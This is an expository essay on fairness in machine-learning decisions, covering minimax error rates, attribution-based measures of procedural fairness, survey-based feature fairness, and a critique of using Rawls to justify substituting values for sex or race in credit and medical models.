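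They then tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. Paid online workers used it to retype the tweets, then rated it. For the African American English tweets, median satisfaction with the system rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using it rose from 70 to 85 percent. For the Standard American English tweets, satisfaction fell slightly.

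High losses can come from typing errors, false records or deliberate sabotage as well as from a neglected group, and the method gives more weight to all of them.

### What error rates leave out

Minimax group fairness is a form of outcome fairness. It is defined only in terms of error rates, so it does not restrict which facts a model uses or how it uses them. If deducting points from unmarried applicants made predictions about the worst-served group more accurate, minimax training would favor the deduction.

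The criterion sometimes removes a fact because it misleads one subgroup, not because it is objectionable. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes a case with two subgroups and two facts. One fact is reliable for everyone, while the other points toward the right answer in one subgroup and the wrong answer in the other. If the two facts are equally strong and a linear model gives them equal weight, its error rate could be 8 percent in the first subgroup and 50 percent in the second. Dropping the misleading fact gives 16 percent in both, which is as low as the higher of the two error rates can go. Under the same criterion, the model would keep an objectionable fact that was informative about both subgroups.

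Minimax training also does not protect neutral links, because every change in the group weights refits the whole model. If the finished model is a lottery, two applicants with identical records may get different decisions. Diana and colleagues mention one procedural advantage, that the finished model need not use a person's race or sex. But the criterion does not require leaving these out, and the models in their experiments did use group labels.

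### The highest error and the lowest position

Papers in this literature often connect their work to Rawls. Hashimoto and colleagues describe theirs as a direct application of his theory, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) presents a "Rawls classifier" that minimizes the highest error rate, which the paper treats as maximizing the lowest utility. Diana and colleagues do not argue from Rawls, but *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) lists their work among applications of his theory.

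Minimax does share one feature with the difference principle, a concern with how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) contrasts the principle on this point with equal error rates, which concern the gap between groups. Rawls, like Mittelstadt and colleagues, would have no reason to prefer model 3 to model 2.

But a principle of distribution has to specify what it distributes. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the rule, here maximizing the minimum, from the measure it applies to. Rawls measures a person's lifetime prospects of primary goods, and accuracy is at most a very small part of these. Lundgard adds that researchers have adopted the difference principle without the principles of liberty and opportunity that take priority over it.

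Even in the autocomplete test, greater accuracy did not necessarily mean greater benefit. Some speakers of African American English may welcome better suggestions, while others may feel insulted when a phone imitates their speech. Lundgard notes that the researchers did not ask whether the workers spoke the dialect, so the test could not show whether its speakers benefited.

Changing the measure can change who counts as worst off. Suppose a lender serves equal numbers of wealthy business owners and low-wage workers. The owners' incomes vary greatly from year to year, so it is harder to predict whether they will repay. The lender can choose between two models (the numbers are invented).

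| | Business owners | Low-wage workers | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Model Q | 22% | 20% | 22% |

Q is the minimax choice. If every error is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, Q results in 30 fewer wrongful refusals than P per 1,000 owners, but 100 more per 1,000 workers. The workers have less income and wealth, so someone who gives priority to the least advantaged would choose P.

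The kind of error can matter as much as the rate. If the mistakes about owners were all loans that they failed to repay, and the mistakes about workers were all wrongful refusals, the workers would have the stronger complaint even though the owners had the higher error rate. A model can also be perfectly accurate about people who are badly off. If everyone in a group is too poor to repay, refusing all of them produces no errors, so they count as the best-served group under minimax. Martinez and colleagues limit their method to data whose labels are unaffected by discrimination, but even correct labels can record the effects of poverty.

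Recent technical work still treats the two positions as the same. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses Diana and colleagues' problem to compare the speed of optimization methods, and describes minimax as "prioritizing the most disadvantaged subpopulation." Its simulated groups differ in how common positive labels are and in how many labels are random, up to 10 percent in the last group. Random labels cannot be predicted, so a group in this test can have a high error rate simply because more of its labels are random.

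Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered from bias. A lender with group labels can avoid the confusion by first identifying the least advantaged group, as Tang and colleagues require, and then capping the errors that harm its members. In the example, a lender that capped wrongful refusals of low-wage workers at 10 percent would choose model P.

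## Credit models with equal outcomes and unequal reasons

A lender can cap every group's error rate and still judge men and women by different standards. Suppose it scores applicants on income and time in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 80. The average applicant earns $50,000, has been in the job for six years and scores 100. A man and a woman apply, each with an income of $40,000 and one year in the job, and the lender refuses both.

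| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost per $1,000 below average | 2 | 1 |
| Points lost per year below average | 2 | 4 |
| Lost for income | 20 | 10 |
| Lost for time in job | 10 | 20 |
| Score | 70 | 70 |

Income accounts for two thirds of the man's shortfall, and time in the job for two thirds of the woman's. This pair passes a test of outcomes, and whole groups may pass too. Suppose half of each group earns an average income in a brand-new job, and the other half earns $35,000 after six years. The lender approves the men with new jobs (88 points) and the women with low incomes (85), and refuses everyone else. Half of each group gets a loan, and if everyone would have repaid, the error rates match too. But a woman with a new job can object that a man with the same record got a loan.

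A model can do this without using sex as an input, for example by giving more weight to job tenure in occupations where most workers are women.

### Comparing the contributions of each input

Researchers measure such differences with feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. In the example, an input's contribution is its distance from the average multiplied by its weight. A neural network has no single weight for each input, so researchers need a more general method. Integrated gradients starts from a reference applicant, called the baseline, and moves toward the actual applicant in small steps, adding up how much each input changes the score along the way. The contributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. Another method, SHAP, reveals the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

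Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use integrated gradients to explain each person's score twice. For someone who repaid a loan, one explanation uses the average man who repaid as the baseline, and the other uses the average woman who repaid. They scale both sets of input contributions to the same length, so that only the proportions matter, and measure the distance between the two sets. A distance of zero means that the inputs contribute in the same proportions with either baseline. They add this distance to the training objective as a penalty.

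They compared seven methods: ordinary training, five existing fairness methods and their own. They trained five models with each method on each of four data sets (German Credit, COMPAS, Adult and a set of bank marketing records), 140 models in all. Their method reduced the average distance from 0.190 to 0.066 on German Credit and from 0.191 to 0.054 on Adult, with almost no loss of predictive performance.

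Each model also has an outcome gap, based on the differences between the groups' true and false positive rates. Across the 140 models, this gap explained about 6 percent of the variance in the distance between explanations (R² = 0.059, r = 0.244). The correlation was 0.383 on German Credit, 0.263 on the bank records, close to zero on Adult and slightly negative on COMPAS.

Even this weak link may come largely from Popoola and Sheppard's own method, which trains a model to lower both numbers at once. On German Credit, the correlation across the seven methods' published averages is about 0.65, but it falls to 0.06 without their method. Chance also weakens the correlation, because each German Credit model had only about 200 test records and the outcome gaps varied widely between runs. The results support the claim that a small outcome gap does not guarantee similar explanations, but they do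 not show precisely how closely the two are related.

The COMPAS results are harder to use. Five of the seven methods had the same outcome gap, 0.023, while their distances ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. But the models predicted almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.967. Other researchers' models are right about 68 percent of the time on the same number of COMPAS records. One of the inputs may have nearly revealed the answer, leaving the fairness methods little to change. In a further test on COMPAS, an ordinary model had a distance of 0.030, lower than the 0.034 the new method achieved in the main comparison, so distances from different runs are not comparable.

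### The same rule with two baselines

A more basic problem is that the measure can show a difference even when a model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a score adds 1 point per $1,000 of income and 2 points per year in the job, for men and women alike. An applicant earns $60,000 and has been in the job for 11 years. The average man earns $50,000 and the average woman $40,000, and both have been in their jobs for six years.

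| Baseline | Income contributes | Time in job contributes | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average man | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Average woman | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The two shares differ only because men and women have different average incomes. Halving the weight on income doesn't reduce the difference, since the shares become 33 and 50 percent. The difference becomes small only if one input dominates the score. At a tenth of its original weight, for example, income contributes 9 and 17 percent. A penalty on this difference can therefore produce a model that gives income almost no weight, or nearly all the weight, even if nobody objected to how the model used income. Tang and colleagues warn against this when they ask that repairs leave neutral components alone.

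### Matching borrowers with similar finances

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, make a similar criticism of group-specific baselines and use a different design for credit decisions. They match each person with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They explain both people's credit scores from the same baseline, so a difference in group averages cannot by itself create a difference in the explanations. Their measure of the difference between the two explanations runs from 0 for contributions in identical proportions to 1 for exactly opposite ones, with a value of about 0.71 for contributions that have nothing in common.

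The paper calls it hidden bias when a matched pair gets the same decision for different reasons. The table gives the average score for three of the seven methods compared, with the share of people in the hidden bias category in brackets.

| Data | Ordinary training | Training for equal error rates | Training for similar reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 (68%) | 0.54 (90%) | 0.21 (17%) |
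| Adult | 0.48 (68%) | 0.60 (93%) | 0.08 (1%) |
| Mortgages, 2024 | 0.36 (51%) | 0.39 (51%) | 0.16 (1%) |
| Simulated | 0.29 (39%) | 0.62 (99%) | 0.28 (30%) |

(The middle column is a method by Agarwal and colleagues. For mortgages, the discussion in the article gives 0.26 instead of 0.16.)

On the Adult dataset, training for equal error rates reduced the outcome gap from 0.124 to 0.048, but the reasons became less alike. Popoola and Sheppard point out that part of the rise in hidden bias comes from pairs being treated more equally than before. If a method makes the decisions in a pair agree but leaves the reasons different, the pair moves from "different decision, different reasons" to "same decision, different reasons," which counts as hidden bias.

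The simulated data suggest how high a fair model might score. Only ten financial features, unrelated to group membership, determined the correct answers, and the ordinary model predicted those answers almost perfectly. It still scored 0.29, and the measure put 39 percent of people in the hidden-bias category. With ten features, even a person's nearest match can be quite different from them, so imperfect matches probably cause some of the hidden bias in the other rows too.

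On German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard also tried training a model to have similar reasons for its decisions across groups, without any condition on outcomes. The outcome gap fell to exactly zero. This could be because the model approved everyone, which is a simpler explanation than theirs, that consistent reasoning naturally promotes equal outcomes. In these data, 70 percent of applicants are good risks, so a model that approves everyone has no gap between groups and an F1 score of 0.8235, the same score this model had. They also report that strong penalties pushed models toward giving nearly everyone the same prediction. The Adult result is more convincing because that model still distinguished well between high and low earners.

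### Whether a consistent process leads to equal outcomes

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between procedural fairness and outcome fairness, which they call "distributive fairness", in both directions. They drew 100 pairs of similar people from two groups, calculated each person's SHAP contributions, and tested whether the two groups' contributions could have come from the same distribution. A p-value near 1 means the test found no difference, and a p-value near 0 means the reasons clearly differ.

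They then trained models on one simulated and six real data sets, with and without a penalty for giving similar people different reasons. Three of the real sets had small gaps to begin with, so they resampled them to make the gaps larger. These are the averages:

| | Ordinary training | Penalty for different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Consistency of reasons (p-value) | 0.16 | 0.92 |
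| Gap in selection rates | 19.1 points | 12.2 points |

More consistent reasons usually came with more equal selection rates. COMPAS was the exception, where the gap widened from 23.9 to 26.1 points.

The reverse did not hold. Wang and colleagues used three methods to train models for equal selection rates, and the reasons remained inconsistent. On COMPAS and a set of law-school records, the reasons were less consistent than in the ordinary models, which had been fairly consistent. The models had begun to favor the disadvantaged group directly. For example, if men score 10 points higher on average because of their records, a model can close the gap by adding 10 points to every woman's score, but sex then becomes one of the reasons for its decisions.

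A further experiment isolated the effect of the process. It removed information about group membership from the six real data sets, assigned people to two groups by coin toss, and trained models to give the groups different reasons. The selection rates of these random groups differed by 21 to 47 points.

A consistent process can still produce unequal outcomes. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built models using only features weakly correlated with sex or race. On Dutch census data and COMPAS, these models got the highest possible consistency score, 1.000, but their selection rates differed between groups by 14.0 and 18.2 points. The models reproduced differences already in the groups' records.

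These consistency scores need careful interpretation because a high p-value shows only that the test detected no difference. With 100 pairs, the test can miss a small difference, and with 10,000 it might detect one too small to matter. A rise from 0.62 to 0.98, as on COMPAS, is therefore a poor measure of how much the process improved. The distance between explanations would be a better measure.

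### Asking people which facts are fair to use

An older measure does not look inside the model at all. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in 2018 to ask people which features they consider fair:

process fairness = people who consider every feature in the model fair ÷ all people asked

In symbols, this is |⋂ U_f| / |U|, where U is the set of people surveyed, U_f is the set who approve of feature f, and the intersection is taken over all the features in the model.

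Suppose 100 people judge the three features a lending model uses, and 95 approve of income, 90 of repayment records and 40 of neighborhood. The model's score is the share of people who approve of every feature it uses. That share is between 25 and 40 percent, depending on how much the groups of objectors overlap. Without neighborhood, it would be between 85 and 90 percent. Removing a feature can never lower the score, and a lender that picked borrowers by lottery would score 100 percent because it would use no features.

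*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists three versions of the measure. The first is based on people's judgments of a feature without further information. The other two are based on whether people still approve of the feature once they know that it makes predictions more accurate, or that it increases the disparity between groups. Popoola and Sheppard report in their summary of the survey work that people strongly preferred criteria about the process.

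Wang and colleagues object that people can approve of a feature without approving of how a model uses it. The lender at the start of this section would score 100 percent if everyone approved of income and time in the job, even though it weighs them differently for men and women. Surveys are also expensive, and their results may vary between populations. But they rely on a similar idea to check their own measure. Wang and colleagues had no independent way to identify a fair process, so they assumed that a model trained only on "fair features" would have one.

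The survey also collects people's judgments, which attributions cannot provide. If a lender deducted the same number of points from every unmarried applicant, men and women with the same marital status could get identical explanations. An objection to using marital status would show up only in people's judgments about it.

### Accepting a decision

Wang and colleagues note that psychologists have found people more willing to support an unfair outcome when they feel that the process was fair. This gives lenders a practical reason to care about process, but acceptance depends on people's beliefs about the process, which can be wrong. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review work showing that developers can make a discriminatory model produce harmless-looking SHAP explanations. An applicant who gets such an explanation may accept the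 refusal, but that doesn't make the decision fairer. Someone may also reject a fair process because of a false rumor.

### When the method changes the reasons

Attribution methods can disagree even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a score equals income squared multiplied by time in the job, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. For an applicant with 1 on both and a baseline of 0 on both, SHAP assigns each input half of the score, because neither adds anything without the other. Integrated gradients assigns two thirds to income and one third to time in the job. Two auditors using different methods could therefore report different reasons for the same decision.

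Wang and colleagues checked their measure with two other attribution methods, while Popoola and Sheppard leave that comparison to future work. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after training cannot certify a fair process. Such explanations can still be useful as a warning. If several methods show that time in the job counts more against women, the lender should investigate.

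Using different reasons for different groups is also not always unfair. The same fact can mean different things in different groups, as creatinine did in the kidney equation. Time in a job might predict repayment differently for men and women if more women leave work to care for children. Giving it the same weight for everyone would then make the reasons equal but the predictions less accurate for at least one group. Someone has to decide whether the difference is a legitimate basis for predictions or another effect of unequal treatment.

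Training a model to use similar reasons also refits the whole model, so it can change the weights on neutral facts, as the earlier fairness constraints did. None of these experiments tests whether neutral facts still affect predictions as they did before.

### Deciding which applicants are alike

All the matched-pair measures depend on a judgment about which people are similar. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard match people on facts including loan amount, age and number of dependents. For mortgages, they leave out location because it can act as a proxy for race. Matching on different facts would produce different pairs and might change how fair the same model appears.

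Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that we cannot make this judgment with any formal measure. They start from the principle that procedures must treat like cases alike. In their example, a mortgage lender accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple in a historically redlined district with poor schools. A fourth has faced no comparable injustice. All four have the same credit risk, so the lender treats them alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider this procedurally unjust because the lender ignores how the first three came to be high risks.

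They think adding race or sex to the model would not be enough. Disadvantages can combine in ways that a sum of separate effects misses, so a Black woman's position may differ from what one would predict from the separate figures for Black people and for women. They ask lenders to gather more information, consider options besides approval and refusal, and give people the benefit of the doubt when the effects of injustice are unclear. If a lender is reasonably sure that injustice has made one of two similar-looking applicants a higher risk, it should offer that applicant a more lenient rate.

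Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach acknowledge that this would be slow and expensive, and that loan officers have prejudices too. They reply that injustice on a massive scale is worse than inefficiency, and that biased decision-makers do more harm when they jump to conclusions. But careful deliberation may not remove the bias, because a loan officer who can choose which hardships count has more room for favoritism than one who must follow a formula.

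A critic could also deny that the lenient rate is a matter of procedure, arguing that the lender's procedure was consistent and that the rate compensates people for an unjust distribution of opportunities. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach allow that someone could accept their practical conclusions without calling them procedural. They also doubt that algorithmic decisions are generally cases of pure procedural justice, because the fairness of such a procedure often depends on its results.

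Their argument shows that a measure of similar reasons cannot determine which applicants should be compared. The measure is still useful once people have decided which applicants are alike, because a lender with thousands of applications needs some way to check that it treats those applicants alike.

### Whose standard applies to everyone

None of these measures accounts for who benefits. The lender at the start could make its reasons equal by applying either the men's weights or the women's to everyone. Suppose that among 100 women, 70 have an average income and a new job, and 30 have a low income and six years in the job. The lender would approve the 30 under the women's weights and the 70 under the men's. Both policies apply the same rule to men and women, so both pass a test for different standards, but using the men's weights gives loans to 40 more women.

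## Whether Rawls's theory justifies the substitutions

A lender that chooses whichever of two sets of weights gives women more loans is following something like the difference principle. Tang and colleagues do the same when they search for reference values, and they cite Rawls in support. The other substitutions were made for different reasons. In the table, gains and losses are relative to the ordinary model for income, the 2009 equation for kidneys, separate premiums for health insurance, and a model that omits the trait in the other cases.

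| Case | Replaced | Value for everyone | Who chooses it | Neutral parts kept? | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, two links | sex, marital status | woman, married | analysts, by searching for women's highest average prediction | yes | women most, men too | the lender, if more borrowers default |
| Income, four links | sex once, marital status three times | man, married, married, single | analysts, by the same search | no, recorded education and work drop out | women and men | well-qualified people, if places are limited |
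| Kidney function | race | non-Black | hospitals that dropped the race term | yes | Black patients seeking a transplant | Black patients who need a higher estimate to get a drug |
| Unemployment profiling | group | population average | the benefits office | yes | jobseekers outside the flagged zip code who want a place | jobseekers inside it who want one |
| Bail | race | population average | the tool's designer | yes | defendants with a record, most of them Black | defendants without one |
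| Car insurance | sex | equally weighted average | the insurer | yes | owners of large engines | owners of small engines |
| Health insurance | sex | man | the insurer, to help women | yes | women | the insurer |

Only the substitutions in the income and health-insurance rows need Rawls's theory to justify them. Using an average requires no view about whom to help, and hospitals arrived at the value "non-Black" by deleting a multiplier.

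### The argument in steps

Tang and colleagues do not number the steps of their case, but it comes to something like this:

1. No agreed test of a fair result exists for automated decisions.
2. Without such a test, a result is fair if it comes from a fair procedure that someone has actually carried out.
3. The principles that make a society's institutions fair also make a decision procedure fair.
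4. One of them, fair equality of opportunity, forbids arbitrary changes to neutral links.
5. Another, the difference principle, requires the reference values that most help the least advantaged.
6. A decision-maker can replace sex or race on one link and leave the rest of the process as it was.
7. So everyone may be scored with the value that most helps the least advantaged.

### Disagreement about the right result

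Tang and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that the statistical criteria conflict, that members of the public disagree about which one is fair, and that philosophers dispute what a just society should equalize. All of this is true, but it shows only that people disagree. Pure procedural justice requires that no independent standard exist, as in gambling. A trial has such a standard, the truth about who committed the crime, even if the jury cannot agree on it. The conflict between statistical criteria shows at most that fairness does not require all of them.

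Several of the cases in the table look more like trials, because measured kidney function is a standard for the estimate and repayment is a standard for a credit score. The gambling model fits better when accurate predictions can't settle the choice. If 60 applicants are equally likely to repay and the lender has money for 50, nothing determines which 50 should get loans, and a lottery would be fair whatever its result.

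Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, rejects the first premise. He argues that procedural fairness rests on one formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups, and that it is a mistake to think satisfying every criterion is impossible. In the first lending example, 80 percent of the flagged applicants in each group would have defaulted, so a flagged applicant in either group had a 20 percent chance of being wrongly flagged. The false positive rates were 20 and 5 percent, but they describe only people already known to be good risks, and a lender who knew that about applicants would not need a model to score them.

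Hinsch considers an exception, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the relevant risk is the false positive rate. Hinsch replies that security staff don't have to act on what only the passenger knows, and that a bank may know more about a customer's chances of repaying a loan than the customer does.

This is a good account of what justifies one refusal, but a less convincing account of how to choose a model. Even without knowing which applicants would repay, a regulator can know that good risks in group A will be wrongly flagged four times as often as those in group B, and can reasonably count that difference against the model.

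Cutoffs also create a problem for the criterion. In Yang and Dobbie's bail example, the model that used race gave defendants with a record a 91 percent risk of missing a hearing if they were Black and 58 percent if they were white. If those figures are exactly right and the court detains everyone above 50 percent, its predictions are correct for 91 percent of the Black defendants it detains and 58 percent of the white ones. By Hinsch's criterion this discriminates against white defendants, although every score is accurate and everyone faces the same cutoff. Even if the court detained all the Black defendants, the share of correct predictions among them would only drop to 80 percent. Hinsch allows a range of tolerable differences, but a difference this large would be hard to fit within it.

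He also accepts much of what critics of objectionable links want to remove. He considers a fact relevant if it predicts the outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome, so a lender may use sex or marital status as long as the predictions are equally reliable for each group. He then applies two separate requirements of distributive justice. The burdens on individuals must be proportionate, even for those whom a bad score hurts most, and they must fit a just overall distribution. A low credit rating may harm someone with little income and education far more than a well-paid professional.

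On this view, the least advantaged get help after the score is calculated rather than through the score itself. This is useful in practice when one number serves several purposes, as an estimate of kidney function does.

### Choosing a procedure by its results

The search picks the reference values that maximize the average prediction for the least advantaged, so it chooses a procedure by its results. This seems to conflict with the second premise, because such a procedure is hardly independent of its results.

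Rawls can reply that he too chooses institutions by their expected effects, namely the prospects they give to people in the worst social position. The procedure is pure in the sense that, once the institutions are running, nobody checks whether a particular person ended up with the right amount or corrects the result. For example, legislators choose tax rules with the difference principle in mind, and officials then apply the rules to each taxpayer. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the relation between procedural and substantive fairness as reciprocal, since people can design procedural constraints to achieve a substantive goal.

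The reply works only if the lender fixes the values before it knows who will apply. In the approval example where only the link from sex was objectionable, the best value depended on how many of the women were married. If a lender repeats the search every month on that month's applicants, a single woman could have a 20 percent chance of approval in March and 15 percent in April because more married women applied in April. Nothing about her has changed, and she could not have predicted the difference. A lender that wants to rely on Rawls should therefore publish its values and keep them for a stated period.

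Tang and colleagues add that their method can treat "a specific individual" as the least advantaged. This goes too far for the same reason. Rawls compares social positions that anyone might occupy, so a rule that a lender designs around one known applicant is closer to a favor.

The reply also limits what Tang and colleagues can infer from their experiments. They describe lower approval rates as a worse state of affairs and treat the makeup of the rejected group as evidence of unfairness. Under pure procedural justice, these figures can be evidence about which rules to adopt, but they cannot show that a particular rejection was unfair.

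### From a society to a single lender

Tang and colleagues call automated decision-making "a microcosm of social institutions." They acknowledge that Rawls was concerned with the structure of those institutions and that his theory covers much more than a prediction model, but they think the theory is valuable to borrow from.

Rawls's theory is about the basic structure, his term for a society's constitution, legal system, economy and other main institutions taken together. This structure shapes people's lives from birth, and most people cannot leave it. In his 1974 essay on maximin, Rawls wrote that the principle is not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, which comes close to explicitly excluding a clinic or a single lender.

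In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to worry about such cases. In his example, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The second patient is worse off, so the difference principle seems to favor treating that patient, which Harsanyi found absurd. He was not satisfied with the reply that the principle applies only on a large scale, because he thought a basic moral principle should hold at any scale.

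Rawls's restriction is easier to defend than Harsanyi suggests, because the parts of a just society can serve different purposes. Taxes and public services can raise the prospects of poor people while banks concentrate on predicting repayment. If each bank also tried to maximize the prospects of the least advantaged, those people might end up worse off, for example if defaults led banks to stop lending in poor areas. Rawls also distinguishes pure procedural justice from dividing a given stock of goods among particular people whose needs are known, which is what a transplant program does when it has one kidney and a list of candidates.

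The cases differ in how far the restriction applies to them. Courts are part of the basic structure, and a rule for calculating bail risk throughout a state belongs to the legal system. The national rules for kidney transplants are similar, since a patient cannot easily avoid them. A small lender with many competitors is furthest from the basic structure. It would be closer if every lender used the same software, which was Creel and Hellman's concern. Hinsch similarly thinks that one employer's preference for men is unfair to the women it rejects, but that the specific wrong of discrimination arises when many employers share the preference and the women have nowhere else to go.

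Even for institutions that everyone must deal with, the difference principle applies to the whole set, not to each one separately. A state could satisfy it with an accurate bail tool and generous legal aid. Rawls's theory can therefore support a favorable reference value as one possible policy, but does not require one.

### Birth, class and drifting coefficients

Tang and colleagues count changes to neutral coefficients among the "arbitrary contingencies" that fair equality of opportunity prohibits. Rawls uses such language for unearned facts about people, mainly the family and class they were born into and their natural talents. Fair equality of opportunity deals with class, and the difference principle limits how much people gain from their talents.

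Changing the coefficient of age from 1 to 1.5 is arbitrary in a different sense, because nobody has given a reason for it. Such a change can still affect equality of opportunity, for better or worse. Suppose a refit changes the weight of unpaid internships, which rich families can more easily afford. Raising the weight worsens the prospects of people from poor families, and lowering it improves them. Rawls's principle counts against the first change and in favor of the second, so it cannot support a general ban on altering neutral links.

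The requirement that someone actually carry out the procedure gives better support. If a review panel approved one weight for age, results from another weight did not come from the approved procedure. Rawls's account of the rule of law, under which officials should apply public rules as written, supports the same conclusion. On these grounds, a lender may not change the weights without telling anyone, but it may publish the new weights and ask the panel again.

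### Average predictions and the worst position

Tang and colleagues maximize an average over the least advantaged group. This is closer to Rawls than it may seem, because he too compares social positions rather than individuals, although the word "maximin" suggests a concern with the single worst-off person.

The choice of group is a bigger problem. In his later restatement, Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their income and wealth, and says they are not a fixed group such as women or members of a race. In *A Theory of Justice*, he allows sex and race to define relevant positions when a society assigns rights unequally on either basis. The Adult test treats women as the least advantaged regardless of what any of them earns.

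Suppose 80 of 100 female applicants are well paid and 20 are poor. One set of reference values raises the predictions of the 80 by 5 points and lowers those of the 20 by 10. The women's average rises by 2 points, so the search ranks this set above leaving everything unchanged, although the poorest women are worse off.

The substitutions can also change which group is worst off. Suppose women's average chance of approval is 40 percent and men's is 50 percent. One set of values would raise women's average to 60 percent and men's to 55, and another would raise both to 58. The search picks the first because it uses only women's average. Someone who wants to maximize the lowest group average would pick the second. Tang and colleagues could fix both problems by defining the group by income and checking after each substitution which group is worst off.

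### What a lender owes the person who loses a place

When places are limited, each new approval displaces someone. In the earlier example with three applicants and one loan, a married woman lost the loan to an unmarried woman with more experience once the lender stopped considering sex and marital status. The married woman might have repaid the loan, and she did nothing wrong.

Rawls would begin his answer to her with legitimate expectations. People are entitled to what the public rules promise them, but they have no claim to a particular set of rules just because it would favor them. The lender owes her advance notice of the rule, the same treatment as everyone else and an honest explanation. It owes her more if it changed the rule after she applied, because she may have given up other offers.

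Her complaint is stronger when the lender could have removed the objectionable influence with either of two values and its choice between them decided the result. This can happen when links interact. The lender then has to say that it chose the value to help people with the worst prospects. This reason is serious if the person who got the place is one of them, or if the policy clearly helps them overall. But a reference value applies to everybody, and in the Adult test using one raised approval rates among men by more than 26 points. A poor woman could lose her place to a rich man whom the lender scored as a married woman, and the lender could not use the difference principle to justify that to her.

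Rawls gives fair opportunity priority over the difference principle, so a benefits office also could not use higher incomes for others to justify giving some people a worse chance at a training place.

### Replacing sex or race on one link

The sixth premise has its own literature. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal graphs misrepresent what sex is. A graph treats sex as a trait that exists by itself and then causes other things, such as the choice of a subject to study. This treatment relies on modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same.

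They draw an analogy to religion. A graph might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that we could have all Catholics attend Saturday synagogue services instead of Mass without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. That is implausible because Mass and the papacy partly constitute Catholicism, as atoms constitute a water molecule.

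Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants got in. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Many researchers treat the effect of sex on choice of department as separate and possibly harmless. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, and part of why discrimination by sex is wrong.

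Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a similar problem about the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. If races do not exist, the claim refers to nothing real. If race is a product of history and power, it is unclear how Nora's race could differ while everything else about her stayed the same. The calculation fits best with the view that race is a physical attribute, which they consider scientifically outdated. They also reject the suggestion to vary only the perception of race, because people disagree about what they are perceiving. They ask designers to state ten kinds of assumption, including what the designers take race to be and whom they consulted about it.

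Tang and colleagues have a partial reply. Their rule only requires entering "man" in one formula, which a computer can always do without knowing what a woman's life would have been like as a man. Similarly, a laboratory can drop the multiplier of 1.159 from the kidney equation without any theory of race. The averages that Pope and Sydnor recommend are equally safe from the objection, since they rely on a statistical association and not on any claim about what sex or race causes.

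But the reply covers only the calculation. An analyst who judges the link from sex to income objectionable and the link from sex to experience neutral has to treat them as separate mechanisms, and Tang and colleagues say their framework rests on modularity. If employers read a gap in a woman's career as a sign of motherhood and a gap in a man's as a sign of failure, then combining "man" on one link with a woman's career history on another describes somebody whom employers would treat differently from both men and women.

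The Folktables test contains a clear example of a constitutive relation. New York's reference values were "without" for disability but "with" for two difficulties that count as disabilities. The difficulties are part of the definition of disability, so there is no causal process between the difficulties and disability for an analyst to interrupt.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep causal models while accepting that race is socially constructed. They compare race to a color. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Red is a more abstract description of the same fact, so changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade. Similarly, changing race in a model means changing some of the features that constitute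 race.

They apply this to an experiment in which researchers sent employers resumes with randomly assigned names. Resumes with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. The name is one of the features that make up race as employers encounter it, so changing the name is a way of changing race. An analyst has to state which features belong to race, and others can then dispute the list. For reference values, this would mean replacing all the features on that list together. An analyst who treated disability and its component difficulties as one fact would never produce New York's combination.

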